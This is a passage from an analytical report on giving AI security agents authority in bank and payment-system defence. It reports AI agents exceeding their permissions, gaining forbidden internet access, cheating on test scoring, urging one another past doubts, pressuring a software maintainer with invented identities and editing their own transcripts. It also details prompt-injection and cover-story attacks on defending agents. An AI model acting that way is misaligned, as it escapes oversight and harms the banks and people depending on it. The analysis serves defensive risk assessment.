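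Demoting an agent should require much less evidence than promoting it, because a needless demotion only slows the bank's response. A new model, a change to the agent's instructions or a major change to the network should send the agent back to shadow mode, although it might move up faster the second time if its decisions on stored cases match the old version's. One wrong containment of a critical system should be enough to restore human approval for that action. For less critical systems, the bank can set a limit on errors in advance. If an agent's claimed error rate is 1 in 1,000 decisions, two errors in 100 would happen by chance only about once in 200 such runs, so the bank should no longer accept that rate.

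The team also needs to watch for gradual decline. The drop that Khanna and colleagues found appeared in the next week's data, so a quarterly review would be too slow. A weekly check could compare the agent's stated confidence with its results, and its rate of proposed actions with the rate during the trial. A sudden rise in proposed actions is a warning the team can see before anyone has worked out which alerts were real.

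The agent will see very few of the service account cases it needs for promotion. If it proposes disabling the account once a month, 14 correct proposals will take more than a year. When someone who answers quickly is on duty, the threshold is 99%, which requires 299 correct proposals. Those would take about 25 years, and the vendor would replace the model many times in that period.

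## How a defending agent can be deceived or exceed its authority

An agent can pass every stage of a trial and still be dangerous to trust with a bank's accounts. Its confidence score does not account for the possibility that the evidence is faked or that the attacker wants the agent to act. The score also does not measure whether the agent will stay within its task, or whether other banks' agents will make the same mistake at the same time.

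### Text that attackers write into the evidence

In a prompt injection, an attacker places text in data that an AI system reads, and the system treats the text as an instruction. For example, a web page might contain a hidden instruction for AI assistants to forward their users' email.

Attackers can plant instructions in the data a language model reads, and the model may follow them because it receives everything as one stream of text. The developer's instructions, the analyst's question and the contents of a log arrive together, and the model has to infer which parts to follow. A programmer can make a database treat whatever a customer types in the name field only as a name. With a language model, developers can label part of the input as untrusted and train the model to ignore instructions in it, but this only makes the model less likely to follow them.

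The problem is worse in a SOC because its agent has to read what attackers write. When someone probes a bank's website, the server records the address requested and the browser name sent with the request, and the visitor can choose both. If a login fails, the server may also record whatever username the visitor typed. An attacker with no password and no access to the bank's network can therefore write text that the bank's agent will read. The bank can't just discard these fields, because they are also evidence of the attack.

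Pandey and Bhujang (2026), in *Poisoning the Watchtower*, measured how often deceptive text in logs misleads a language model. They generated artificial logs of common attacks and added one of four kinds of deceptive text to a field that an attacker could control. They then asked GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, to label each event, summarise it or recommend a response. They counted the deception as successful if the output hid the attack or advised doing nothing. They tested each combination of text, task and defence on 120 malicious logs.

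On average, 26.6% of injections succeeded with no defence and 11.8% with the strongest one. These averages are flattering to the defences because they include two kinds of text that rarely or never worked, and an attacker would use one that does. The success rates for the most effective kind of text in each case are much higher:

| Task | No defence | Log fields marked as untrusted | Marked, and suspicious phrases removed | Marked, and output limited to fixed choices |
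|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label the event | 68% | 17% | 22% | 33% |
| Summarise it | 96% | 75% | 35% | 38% |
| Recommend a response | 39% | 37% | 21% | 20% |

Blunt orders to ignore earlier instructions never made the model label a malicious event harmless. False claims of authority and text that imitated the log's formatting worked far better. In summaries, the model usually left the attack out or played it down without calling it harmless, so a filter that looked only for a harmless verdict would have missed nearly all of these failures. A manager who approves actions based on a summary could be deceived in the same way.

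GPT-4o mini may be unusually easy to fool. In *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* (2026), injection succeeded in 12 of 20 trials on that model and in none of 20 on Anthropic's Claude Haiku. The Claude Haiku result is consistent with a success rate of up to 16%, because the sample was small.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger test, a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts on 13 leading models. The agents were doing jobs such as sorting email and fixing code. To succeed, an attacker usually had to make the agent take a harmful action and keep any sign of it out of the agent's final answer. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Contestants could see the agent's conversation and knew exactly which action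 they had to cause, advantages that real attackers often lack. The models date from late 2025. Gray Swan, the company that ran the competition, has held it several times since, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026).

Even a success rate of 0.5% per attempt would give an attacker about a 50% chance of succeeding within 139 attempts, if the attempts were independent. In the competition, successes kept rising roughly in line with attempts. Sending 139 unusual requests to a bank's website takes little effort, though the bank could notice any of them.

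Text can deceive a defending agent without containing an instruction. In Canale's simulated company, fixed phrases with instructions to close an alert hardly ever worked. Canale then had another model write text for the fields an attacker controls and try again, with no feedback except whether the alert was closed. Google's smaller Gemini model closed 19 of 46 attack cases without any deception. It closed 22% of the rest after the first deceptive attempt and 56% within eight attempts. The larger Gemini 4 closed four of 28 cases without deception and another four after one deceptive attempt. Three further attempts led it to close no more cases.

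The texts that worked were cover stories, such as a claim that the site's engineers had authorised a tool for an urgent repair. Telling a model to treat log fields as data does not help here, because a cover story is false data rather than an instruction. An intruder in the 2 p.m. case might leave a note saying that the release software had moved to a new machine for maintenance.

Human analysts fall for cover stories too, but they can call the engineer to check. An agent needs an equivalent way to check. By Bayes' rule, a reassuring note should barely change the odds of an attack, because an intruder can write one as easily as an engineer can. An entry in the change record is much stronger evidence, as long as the intruder can't write to that record as well.

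Designers usually respond to prompt injection by separating the component that reads logs from the one that acts on them. A model reads the raw logs and can only fill in a form with the account, the machine and the type of event. A second component controls the response tools and receives only the form. If the form has no field for orders, an injected order to disable the payment server never reaches that second component. But the form's entries can still be false. When Pandey and Bhujang limited GPT-4o mini to a few fixed labels, false claims of authority still made it label a third of malicious events harmless.

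Checks outside the model can catch some of these false verdicts. Canale's full system detected 127 attacks, and fixed rules sent 102 of them to analysts regardless of what the model concluded. Canale then tested cover stories on seven of the other 25. The model closed two of the targeted alerts, but analysts would still have seen all seven attacks, because each had also set off an alert that the attacker could not influence. Seven cases are too few to be very reassuring, since the result is consistent with attackers succeeding up to about 35% of the time.

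Shahriar and colleagues found no single type of defence that was strong against determined attackers, efficient to run and broad in coverage. Stronger protection consistently took more time and computing power, which is a real drawback for an agent whose main advantage is speed.

### Attacks staged to provoke a shutdown

Attackers sometimes trigger a defence deliberately because its response harms the victim. Many login systems lock an account after several wrong passwords, so anyone who knows the username can lock the owner out by entering wrong ones. An agent that can disable accounts and isolate servers gives attackers the same opportunity on a larger scale.

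Suppose the intruder in the 2 p.m. case has the service account's password but lacks the key that the software also requires to release payments. If the intruder wants to disrupt the bank's payments, logging in once from an unfamiliar machine may be enough. The agent correctly concludes that someone has stolen the password and disables the account, which stops the payments. The bank would probably record this as a correct containment, which would raise the agent's measured precision.

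The intruder could not have sent a payment, so acting at once saved nothing. In the break-even formula, p was close to 1 but G was zero, so no probability of an attack would have justified the outage. An agent that applies one estimate of G to every stolen service account will get cases like this wrong. It has to establish what each intruder could do next, which is much harder than establishing whether the login was malicious.

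An attacker may not even need to touch the target. Detection systems often pass suspicion from one account or machine to others linked to it, for the good reason that intruders move between them. In Canale's simulation, this raised the share of attacks found among those that crossed several systems from 62% to 81%, within the same budget of false alarms. Each warning sign added 40% of its weight to the risk score of neighbouring accounts and machines:

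new risk = 1 − (1 − old risk) × (1 − added weight)

An alert required a risk of 0.7. If each warning sign on one machine counted as 0.2 in this formula for a linked server, six of them would raise the server's risk from zero to 0.74 (1 − 0.8^6), before any decay over time. Someone who sets off warning signs on a machine they control could therefore make a server they can't reach look suspicious. Canale did not test this. Canale's deception experiments and Pandey and Bhujang's tested only text that hides an attack, so a bank can't use their success rates to estimate how easily someone could provoke its agent into acting.

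Limits enforced by ordinary software can reduce the damage. The software might prevent the agent from isolating more than two servers an hour, however likely the agent rates an attack. It might also let the agent block the unfamiliar machine but not disable the account that logged in from it. This second limit gives an intruder much less reason to provoke the agent, because the response harms the intruder more than the bank.

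Attackers can plan around fixed limits on the agent's actions. If an intruder learns that the agent may isolate only two servers an hour, they can use up that limit with decoy attacks on two servers before attacking a third. Blocking an unfamiliar machine from using an account also does not stop an intruder who has taken over the server that normally uses the account.

### Agents with more authority than their task needs

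The simplest way to let an agent contain attacks across a company is to give it an administrator's account that works everywhere. Anyone who gains control of the agent, by injecting text or stealing its credentials, also gains those powers. Attackers already use AI against defences. Crisanto and colleagues cite an Anthropic study of 832 accounts it banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Interfering with security controls to avoid detection was the most common tactic these users employed AI for.

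An agent can also go beyond its task with no attacker involved, as happened twice in July 2026. The Hugging Face break-in began with a test of how well OpenAI's models could exploit software flaws. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), many of the agents were not supposed to have internet access or any way to communicate with each other, but they gained both. They also compromised parts of OpenAI's research systems and ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, where they obtained a limited amount of private data. About 1,200 agents communicated on an improvised message board and about 700 joined the attack, according to the independent review described in TechCentral.ie's *Hundreds of agents went rogue in lead up to Hugging Face breach*.

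OpenAI attributes much of this behaviour to agents persisting with problems they could not solve. Its models had never correctly answered 198 of the test's 898 problems, and those 198 made up 93% of the problems discussed on the message board. Most of the agents had already found the right answer by cheating, but they continued because they wrongly assumed that the scoring also checked their method.

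Some agents wrote in their reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was probably unauthorised. One agent paused, and another then messaged it to go ahead, with a six-minute deadline. OpenAI found that agents did not consistently distrust goals passed on by other agents. A SOC that divides an investigation among several agents should therefore treat messages between them as another route for bad instructions.

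The second incident took place at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), whose *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a cybersecurity challenge by seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, directed at real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented several identities to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting real-world harm.

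Both GPT-5.6 Sol actions occurred in one run, so Mythos 5 acted outside its task in nine of its 43 runs, or 21%. That rate is not a reliable estimate of how often it would do so again. The runs were not independent, because one agent had left public instructions that later agents found and used. In some runs, a mistake in the task description also led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed.

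Neither incident involved a defensive product. The agents' task was to attack, and the testers had relaxed the usual safeguards to see what the models could do. AISI's agents did not escape, because AISI had deliberately allowed internet access. AISI also can't say how likely such behaviour is elsewhere, or how far the agents believed they were in a fictional exercise. A bank therefore can't infer from either incident how often a security agent would exceed its authority.

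The incidents are more useful as evidence about controls. OpenAI's agents got around restrictions the company believed were in place. AISI's agents did things nobody had thought to forbid, since AISI had not told them to leave real people alone. A defensive agent that can't find an intruder it has orders to remove might also try increasingly drastic measures. Unlike the test agents, it would start with working credentials from the bank.

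The standard precaution is to limit what those credentials allow. For example, a bank could give the agent its own identity that can only isolate office laptops, with permissions that expire after each task. An intruder who hijacked the agent could then isolate laptops, which would be a nuisance but would not stop payments.

Narrow credentials work only if the software that enforces them has no exploitable flaws. OpenAI's agents gained administrator access to an internal research cluster, which nobody had given them. Narrow credentials also don't stop an agent from misusing a permission it legitimately holds. Dziemian and colleagues chose harmful actions that were close to each agent's job, such as marking an important email as read while sorting an inbox. Similarly, an agent with permission to disable payment accounts can do serious damage without exceeding its permissions. If the bank narrows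 those permissions further, the agent can do less when an intruder moves to a machine it has no permission to act on.

Because of these gaps, a bank also needs to monitor the agent from outside. TechCentral.ie reports that the review of the Hugging Face attack found that agents had worked out how to "spoof, edit or delete" their own transcripts. A bank should keep the record of an agent's actions on a system that the agent cannot change.

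Someone also has to understand the record and act on it. OpenAI missed several warning signs, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). One of its teams had seen agents using the message board and reaching the internet in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security incident in early July did not know how significant this was. At AISI, the unsanctioned behaviour began on 25 July, and general security monitoring flagged it on 28 July. Staff stopped every run within an hour of the alert, but three days would be far too long for such behaviour to go unnoticed in an agent with authority over payment accounts.

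### One product failing at many firms

On 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update to its security software, and Windows computers that installed it crashed and could not restart normally. Microsoft estimated that the update affected 8.5 million machines, less than 1% of all Windows computers. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and hospitals and banks lost services. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but staff had to repair many machines by hand, which took days in some organisations.

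That outage happened because many organisations had given the same product deep access to their machines and received the same mistake at nearly the same time. No attacker or AI agent caused it. A supplier that changes the language model behind a popular security agent could create similar conditions. The fault might be harder to recognise than a crashed computer, because an agent that wrongly disables accounts at twenty banks will give each bank a plausible explanation of the attack it supposedly stopped.

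A bank can't detect the risk that many banks' agents will fail together by measuring its own agent's accuracy. Suppose ten banks install the same routine software update, and each bank's agent has a 1% chance of mistaking it for an attack and disabling the payment account. If the agents' errors are independent, the chance that all ten banks stop paying together is 0.01^10, which is negligible. If the banks use the same agent with the same settings, the chance could be close to 1%. Each bank would measure a 1% error rate in both cases.

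Attackers also benefit from this similarity. If a cover story deceives one bank's agent, they can try it on every other customer of the same product.

Many firms can also lose the same agent at once. In 2026 the US government issued an export control order after concerns that users could bypass the safeguards on Claude Fable 5. Crisanto and colleagues report that Anthropic then cut off all foreign users from that model and Mythos 5. Any bank outside the United States whose defences ran on those models would have lost access to them at the same time. The government later let 100 vetted American organisations, including banks, use Mythos 5, and eventually lifted the order after Anthropic added a new safeguard.

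Suppliers can reduce the risk of a bad update by releasing each update to a few customers first. This would probably have caught a fault as obvious as CrowdStrike's. It is less effective against a weakness that appears only when an attacker triggers it, because by then every customer may have the update.

Banks can also choose different suppliers, or use a second supplier's system to check the first. The benefit depends on how different the products are. *Frontier and agentic AI*, a paper from Dubai's financial regulator, the DFSA, warns that a varied list of direct suppliers can hide reliance on the same models, infrastructure and identity services. Nearly all the research systems that Shahriar and colleagues surveyed were built on OpenAI's GPT models. Commercial products may be more varied, but a bank would have to ask each supplier which model it uses.

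Using different models helps only partly. Dziemian and colleagues identified 95 attacks that worked on Qwen, Alibaba's model family, but on none of the closed models. They also found general strategies that worked in 21 of their 41 scenarios and against several model families, so two agents from different developers may be deceived in the same way. Requiring both agents to agree before disabling an account would reduce mistaken shutdowns, but it would also let an attacker prevent a response by deceiving only one of them.

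Decisions that are each correct can together cause a failure, for instance if several banks under the same attack all stop sending payments. DFSA warns that defensive actions which protect one institution can together amplify a disruption, and that no single firm or country can fully assess this risk. A bank can test how its own agent responds to a suspicious login, but it cannot test what its competitors' agents would do at the same moment.

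## The case for keeping such agents out of payment systems

An operator worried about these failures could bar AI agents from containing, changing or restarting anything in the payment core, the machines that settle money. People and playbooks with fixed conditions could still act there. Agents could continue to isolate laptops in the office network, and might even read the core's logs.

The argument for this rule starts with the harm that mistakes can cause. A wrong payment may be irreversible, and a mistaken shutdown stops payments for everyone who uses the system, most of whom have few other ways to pay. The operator must also be able to explain and reproduce every change, and a named person must answer for it. An agent makes mistakes, does not always make the same decision in the same situation, and cannot be held responsible, so it should have no authority in the core of a payment system.

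Much of this reasoning comes from discussions of AI that makes payments, and only some of it carries over to AI that defends them.

### Payments that nobody can take back

Because settlement is final, an agent that sent $20 million to the wrong bank could not retrieve it. A defending agent should not be sending payments, but it could still cause a wrong one. An intruder might hijack an agent that has access to the message-release server and use it to send payments. The agent might also restore the server from an earlier copy in which settled payments are still queued, and the software would send them again.

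Even a plain shutdown can lead to duplicate payments, if a bank wrongly assumes a payment failed and sends it again. When its payment services failed in February 2021, the Federal Reserve told customers not to resend files while it cleared the backlog, according to Banking Dive (2021). *Best Practices for Mitigating Systemic Risk*, from the Payments Risk Committee, a private-sector group that the New York Fed sponsors, advises banks to have a procedure for payments that are still unconfirmed when Fedwire goes down.

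Finality is also a reason to act quickly, because fraudulent payments are final too. It therefore supports a narrower rule than exclusion, under which an agent has no power to create, alter, release or replay a payment. The agent could still disable the service account in the 2 p.m. case, but whether it should depends on how much harm an unnecessary outage would cause.

### What an outage costs

In the 2021 outage, the Fed became aware of a problem at 11:15 a.m. that affected all 14 of its services. Fedwire was down from about 12:40 p.m. to 3:15 p.m., according to the Associated Press (2021), roughly 35 minutes longer than the two-hour target. Banking Dive reports that a Fed spokeswoman called it human error and blamed "an automated data center maintenance process that was inadvertently triggered during business hours". Staff normally run such tasks after hours.

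The process ran at the wrong time, and nothing in that explanation suggests an attack or a fault in the process itself. A defending agent could easily make the same mistake, because the safety of an action depends on when it is taken as well as which machine it affects. Isolating a Fedwire server for inspection might disturb nobody between 7 p.m. and 9 p.m. Eastern time, when the system is closed, but could delay thousands of banks at noon.

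But the spokeswoman was describing routine maintenance automation, so a ban on AI agents would not have prevented the 2021 outage. An operator that takes the outage as a warning has just as much reason to examine its own scripts and playbooks.

The harm an outage does depends heavily on its timing and length. T2, the euro area's RTGS system, failed on 29 June 2026 and again on 6 July, and the European Central Bank (ECB) traced both failures to one software update. The second lasted about 40 minutes in the early hours, and a treasurer at a large bank still saw some delays at the start of business, according to The Paypers' *ECB's T2 payment system hit by second outage* (2026). In 2025, a hardware failure had stopped T2 for seven hours and delayed wages and welfare payments for thousands of people. An operator that uses the 2025 outage to estimate the harm from a wrong containment will reject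 almost any automatic action, but it may accept several if it bases the estimate on the 40-minute outage.

Payment systems already fail fairly often without AI agents. In Central Banking's *Number of unplanned outages in RTGS systems doubles* (2026), 38 central banks reported an average of 2.2 unplanned outages in their real-time gross settlement (RTGS) systems over the past year, up from an average of one among 40 central banks a year earlier. Some of the increase may come from a change in which banks responded, or from a few systems with many outages. Still, an agent that caused one more outage a year would raise the average operator's total by almost half, so it would have to prevent something worse to be worth having.

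A shutdown at one bank usually does less harm than a shutdown at the payment system's operator. Central Bank of India, a commercial bank despite its name, had a fault in its system for outgoing RTGS payments from 15 to 17 October. Its management shut down and isolated the affected machines, according to the Telugu newspaper Sakshi's report *సాంకేతిక సమస్య.. ఆర్టీజీఎస్ సేవలు పునరుద్ధరణ*. This was a decision by people, not software, and the bank said customers lost no money. A mistaken shutdown by an agent at such a bank might be bearable, but at one of the few very large banks whose payments fund everyone else's, it could come close to a failure of the whole system.

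### Few other ways to pay

On 1 December 2026, OMFIF, a think tank on central banking, and Giesecke+Devrient, which makes banknotes and payment technology, published a survey of 25 central banks. More than 70% said that a 24-hour total failure of the main payment systems would be a "critical" or "significant" threat to financial stability, according to Boursorama's *Une étude révèle que les banques centrales s'inquiètent des attaques*, a Reuters report in French. Only two of the 25 (8%) expected offline payments to be widely available during such a failure. Tronco (2026) emphasises in *Central banks call a 24-hour payments outage a 'critical or significant' threat* that the other 92% said these would be limited or unavailable.

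The survey is good evidence that central banks fear a long outage, but much weaker evidence about defending agents. Twenty-four hours is more than three times as long as the 2025 failure of T2, and staff would probably reverse a mistaken containment sooner than that. The central banks were also thinking about attacks, and an attack that nobody stops in time could cause the same outage. Giesecke+Devrient also has a commercial interest, since the survey report recommends payment methods that work offline, such as central bank digital currencies.

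Offline payments would not replace an RTGS system. Sweden's central bank and a large group of firms agreed that, by 1 July 2026, people should be able to buy essential goods by card during a network failure, according to the Riksbank's *Payments Report 2026* (2026). Offline card payments would help people buy food, but they could not settle a $500 million transfer between two banks.

For large dollar payments, the main alternative to Fedwire is CHIPS, a private system owned by banks. The Payments Risk Committee advises banks to prepare to move urgent payments there, which works only if both the sender and the recipient belong to CHIPS. Other banks would have to pay through a member and would need credit from it, because they would normally use Fedwire to fund their account there. If the Fed did not expect to recover before the next business day, it could process critical payments by hand.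 These arrangements might handle the most urgent payments, but not Fedwire's normal volume.

A bank that loses only its own connection to Fedwire has alternatives, because Fedwire is still running. The Federal Reserve tells such a bank to switch to a data centre in another region or a backup connection, or to use a "buddy bank" arranged beforehand. If these fail, authorised staff can have a small number of critical payments processed manually. The lack of substitutes is therefore a stronger reason for the operator to exclude agents than for a bank to do so. The bank should still check that its backup site does not log in with a service account that its agent can disable.

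### Explaining and reproducing a change

Payment infrastructure is deterministic, meaning the same input always gives the same result. *How Agentic AI Will Reshape Payments*, a note for the IMF by Davidovic and Tourpe (2026), contrasts this with language models, which sample each piece of text from a range of likely ones, so the same prompt can produce different answers. Developers can reduce this variation by lowering a setting called temperature, which makes a model favour the most likely text, but Davidovic and Tourpe argue that this does not guarantee reproducibility or make an individual decision legally interpretable.

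One proposal has three layers. In the first, agents work out what a customer wants and plan how to get it. In the second, fixed rules decide whether to authorise the payment. In the third, a deterministic system settles it. This keeps adaptive reasoning in the first layer, away from irreversible steps.

This is a serious argument for excluding agents from settlement, but Davidovic and Tourpe apply it to agents that start payments for customers. They stress the danger of an adaptive system making irreversible payments without proper controls. Disabling an account is different. It is logged in one line, and any engineer can repeat or undo it, so only the agent's choice of that action is hard to reproduce.

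Human choices are also hard to reproduce. Two analysts may disagree about the same alert, and one analyst may decide differently at the end of a long shift. Operators let people act in the core anyway, so they can't treat reproducibility as an absolute condition. They can reasonably demand a complete record of what the agent read, which version of the model it used and what it did. A playbook gives them more, because an engineer can run it again on the same inputs and find the faulty rule. If an agent makes the right choice on a second run, the engineer still doesn't know why it made the wrong one the first time.

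### An AI cash manager's decisions

The experiment by Aldasoro and Desai, economists at the BIS and the Bank of Canada, gives some idea of how repeatable such choices are. They asked o3, an OpenAI model that reasons before answering, to act as a bank's cash manager. They described each situation in a few sentences on the ChatGPT website, without connecting the model to a real or simulated RTGS system. They asked each question ten times, each time in a new session.

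| Situation | Usual answer | Runs with that answer, of ten |
|---|---|---|
| The bank has $10 and two $1 payments waiting. An urgent $10 payment may arrive next period. | Hold both payments | 10 |
| The bank has $10, with payments of $1 and $2 waiting. It has a 90% chance of receiving $2 now, and a 50% chance of an urgent $10 payment next period. | Send $1, hold $2 | 9 |
| The bank must decide how much money to set aside at a cost of 1.5%. It owes $5 now and has a 90% chance of owing $10 next period. In each period it has a 99% chance of receiving $5. | Set aside $5 | 8 |

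Aldasoro and Desai conclude that the model follows prudent cash-management practice and that its answers become slightly less consistent as the problems get harder. Ten runs of three questions are too few to measure how often its answers would vary in real use. But an operator that requires the same answer every time would already have to reject the model.

In the second situation, the model usually sent the $1 payment and held back the $2 payment, but sending the larger one would have carried no extra risk. The bank would have $9 left after sending $1, or $8 after sending $2, and in either case it would need the incoming $2 to cover the urgent payment. Aldasoro and Desai also call the model's decision less than fully optimal.

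In the first situation, the model still held both payments in all ten runs when the chance of an urgent payment was only 0.5%. That is consistent, but delaying payments over a one-in-200 chance adds to the risk of gridlock. Aldasoro and Desai acknowledge that the model's decisions were based only on its own bank's costs. They leave the interaction between several banks' agents to later work.

The third situation bears directly on the demand for explanations. Setting aside $5 was sensible. In its reasoning, though, the model considered what would happen if both incoming payments failed, and put the chance of having to borrow at 0.00045. The failure of either payment would be enough to leave the bank short if the $10 payment arrived:

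chance of a shortfall = 0.9 × (1 − 0.99²) ≈ 1.8%

That is about 40 times the model's figure. A supervisor who read only the decision would have found nothing wrong, but filing the reasoning as the official explanation would have created a false record of why the bank acted.

Aldasoro and Desai also had ChatGPT fill in an online form of multiple-choice questions without help. Some of the questions described suspicious instructions, such as several $50 million transfers from a client who usually sent between $1 million and $5 million. The model tended to refer these instructions to a person.

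That is the closest the experiment comes to security, and it is not very close. The form offered verifying or flagging the payment as possible answers, and asking a person carried no penalty. In the 2 p.m. case, the bank may lose its money by waiting for a person. Nobody tried to deceive the model with false logs, and it had no accounts to disable or servers to isolate. The model also played a bank that uses the payment system, so its answers don't show how an agent would behave at the operator.

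Aldasoro and Desai think purpose-built AI could take over routine cash management with a person in the loop, so they would not keep AI out of payments altogether. Davidovic and Tourpe go further and say the BIS found that agents can "independently manage liquidity" in RTGS systems. If they mean Aldasoro and Desai's experiment, they overstate what it showed, because it consisted of written questions.

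### Who answers for the agent

Someone at the operator has to answer for what an agent does, just as Bendigo and Adelaide Bank had to answer for its weak controls. The agent itself can't be fired, fined or made to explain its actions to a regulator.

Holding people responsible does not by itself require human approval of each action. The Fed's spokeswoman attributed the 2021 outage to human error, even though an automated process had stopped the services. Responsibility lay with the people who ran the process. A manager could likewise sign a mandate that lets an agent disable certain accounts, and take responsibility for every use of it.

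A manager who signs off on an agent may not know what she is approving. With a playbook, she can read what the software will do and when, but with an agent she can read only what it is allowed to do, and she has to assume that it may do any of those things at the worst possible moment. She could reasonably accept that for office laptops. If she accepted it for the message-release server, she would be answerable for an outage that she could not have foreseen and that her approval would do little to prevent.

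An operator also cannot count on passing the loss to its supplier. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September 2026 that AI developers should be liable for what they build. But Rebekah Jurata, a nominee for assistant secretary, took no position when a senator asked who should be responsible for an unauthorised transfer by a rogue agent, according to FedScoop's *Treasury nominee noncommittal on responsibility for rogue AI agents in accounts*. Bessent was discussing AI in general and Jurata was discussing agents in customers' accounts, but the law on defensive agents is unlikely to be any clearer.

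### What officials have said

Christopher Waller, the Federal Reserve governor who oversees the regional Reserve Banks, said in a February 2026 speech that "break things and ask forgiveness" won't work at a central bank and that AI can amplify errors as quickly as it amplifies efficiency. The speech, *Operationalizing AI at the Federal Reserve* (Waller, 2026), calls for clear guardrails on how and where the Fed uses AI, rigorous testing of models and human accountability for decisions.

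Waller does not mention security agents in payment systems, let alone call for a ban on them. He spends most of the speech urging staff to use AI more. Every Reserve Bank employee has access to an internal AI tool, and using AI is "not optional". Hundreds of developers have adopted coding assistants, and one told Waller that two days' work now took two hours. He does not say whether any code written with these assistants runs in Fedwire. If an operator barred agents from its core but ran AI-assisted code there, AI would still affect the core, although engineers could test the code before it went live.

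A working group that OMFIF convened with ten central banks found that most of them used AI only for low-risk tasks such as summarising reports and flagging anomalies, according to NDTV Profit's *Central Banks Using AI For Low-Risk Processes, Wary Of Cybersecurity*. The banks worried that models misread unusual situations, which central banks exist to handle, and they wanted people to keep making the decisions. This is a general attitude to AI rather than a rule about defending payment systems.

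The New York Fed's *Agentic AI and Payments* (2025), the minutes of an advisory meeting, records a discussion of agents that make payments. Speakers from Google Cloud, Stripe and Visa raised questions of trust, accountability and auditability. They also said institutions were anticipating a time when agents might be deterministic enough to work without human intervention. On that view, the lack of reproducibility is a reason to exclude agents only until the technology improves.

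In November 2026 the Bank Policy Institute, which represents large American banks, argued that the agents customers use to manage their money should not yet have access to financial accounts. It said a prompt injection could let a thief empty an account, and that models' resistance to such attacks was "not nearly good enough". A defending agent is also vulnerable to prompt injection, but the bank chooses that agent, sets its permissions and can switch it off. The Institute's members could keep customers' agents out of accounts and still use their own agents for security.

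None of these statements prohibits defensive agents in the payment core. An operator may have such a rule without publishing it, since few organisations describe their defences in detail. But strict exclusion is an inference from the general principles that Waller and the others state, and they have not endorsed it. Those principles are also compatible with an agent that investigates freely and acts within tight limits.

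### Fraud models already refuse payments

Banks have let software refuse payments for decades. In the 1980s, American Express used a rule-based system to help authorise card purchases, and by the 1990s Visa and others were scoring each payment for fraud with neural networks, which learn patterns from past cases. Davidovic and Tourpe point out that these models only detected and scored. But a card company typically adds a rule that declines any payment above a certain score, and nobody reviews the decision before it takes effect. An advocate of agents might argue that banks that accept this should also accept an agent that disables an account.

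The main difference between a fraud model and a security agent is how many payments a single mistake can stop. Suppose a bank sends 5,000 large payments a day and its fraud model wrongly holds one in every thousand. Five payments a day are late, and staff can call each customer affected. If an agent wrongly disables the service account that sends the payments at 2 p.m., with 2,000 still in the queue, all 2,000 are held. The fraud model would take 400 days to wrongly hold that many.

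A fraud model also chooses from a short, fixed list: approve, decline or send for review. Customers soon complain about its wrong decisions, so the bank can measure its error rate within weeks. Measuring the error rate of an agent with power over the service account could take years.

A bad update could make a fraud model decline every payment, which would be as disruptive as disabling the account. A bank can guard against this by switching the model off when refusals suddenly rise, but that safeguard doesn't work for an action that is catastrophic the first time it is taken.

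The comparison therefore weakens the claim that a person must approve every intervention in payments, but it doesn't justify giving an agent power over the whole queue. In the 2 p.m. case, software might hold only payments to recipients the bank has never paid before and let the rest through. That would stop many thefts with much less disruption than disabling the account, and a classifier or even a fixed rule could do it without an agent.

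### The most valuable target and the slowest defence

Keeping agents out of the payment core seems to leave it worse defended than an office laptop. An agent could isolate the laptop in two minutes, but the server that releases payment messages, where speed matters most, would stay exposed to an intruder until a manager could be reached by phone to approve isolating it.

The rule would still allow some fast defences, such as playbooks, which suit the core payment system better than an office network. Employees open new programs and visit new websites all day, so unusual behaviour on a laptop is common and usually harmless. The service account should log in from only one or two known machines and do a few things on a known timetable, so the bank can write down what is normal and block much of the rest. The bank can also staff the night shift, which an operator that settles trillions of dollars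 a day can afford.

Fixed rules can still miss attacks that nobody foresaw, as they did in Canale's simulation. A rule about logins would not stop an intruder who used the right machine at the right time and changed only the recipients' account numbers. An agent might notice that the numbers no longer matched the invoices. It could report this to the person on duty without having any authority to act, and the only delay would be the minutes that person took to respond. By the break-even formula, a delay that short would rarely justify letting the agent act alone.

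A related complaint is that attackers don't follow such limits and will use the most capable agents they can get without asking anyone's approval. Christine Lagarde, the ECB's president, said in November 2026 that AI-driven cyberattacks were the only thing keeping her awake at night, according to Boursorama.

This is a good reason to want a better defence, but it does not show that an agent with authority to act would be one. Mistakes do less harm to an attacker than to a defender. Mythos Preview took over the UK AI Security Institute's first test network in three of ten attempts, which is a striking success for an attacker, but a defending agent that chose correctly three times in ten would shut down healthy payment systems most of the time it acted. If such agents are kept out of payment systems, defenders can still use the same models to search their own software for flaws, read logs and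 rehearse attacks, none of which requires power over live payments.

The complaint would be stronger if tests showed AI attackers getting around fixed rules inside a payment core faster than a well-staffed team could respond. The Institute's tests didn't include such a team, so they can't show whether this happens.

### An agent outside the core can still stop it

The hardest practical problem with excluding these agents is deciding where the payment core ends. Payment machines depend on services they share with the rest of the organisation. A directory holds login accounts and checks logins, network equipment carries messages, and other software creates and manages the servers. An agent with authority over any of these could stop payments even if it had no access to the payment machines themselves.

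Central banks have already had outages that spread in this way, with no agent involved. Staff at the Reserve Bank of Australia were using the software that sets up its virtual servers to make a planned change across the bank when an error started a process that disrupted servers at random for about 25 minutes. Some real-time payments settled up to five days late, according to Finextra's *Red faced RBA found wanting in crippling payments outage*. The bank's own review attributed the outage to a failure to follow its change-management policy and to gaps in controls that let the error spread quickly.

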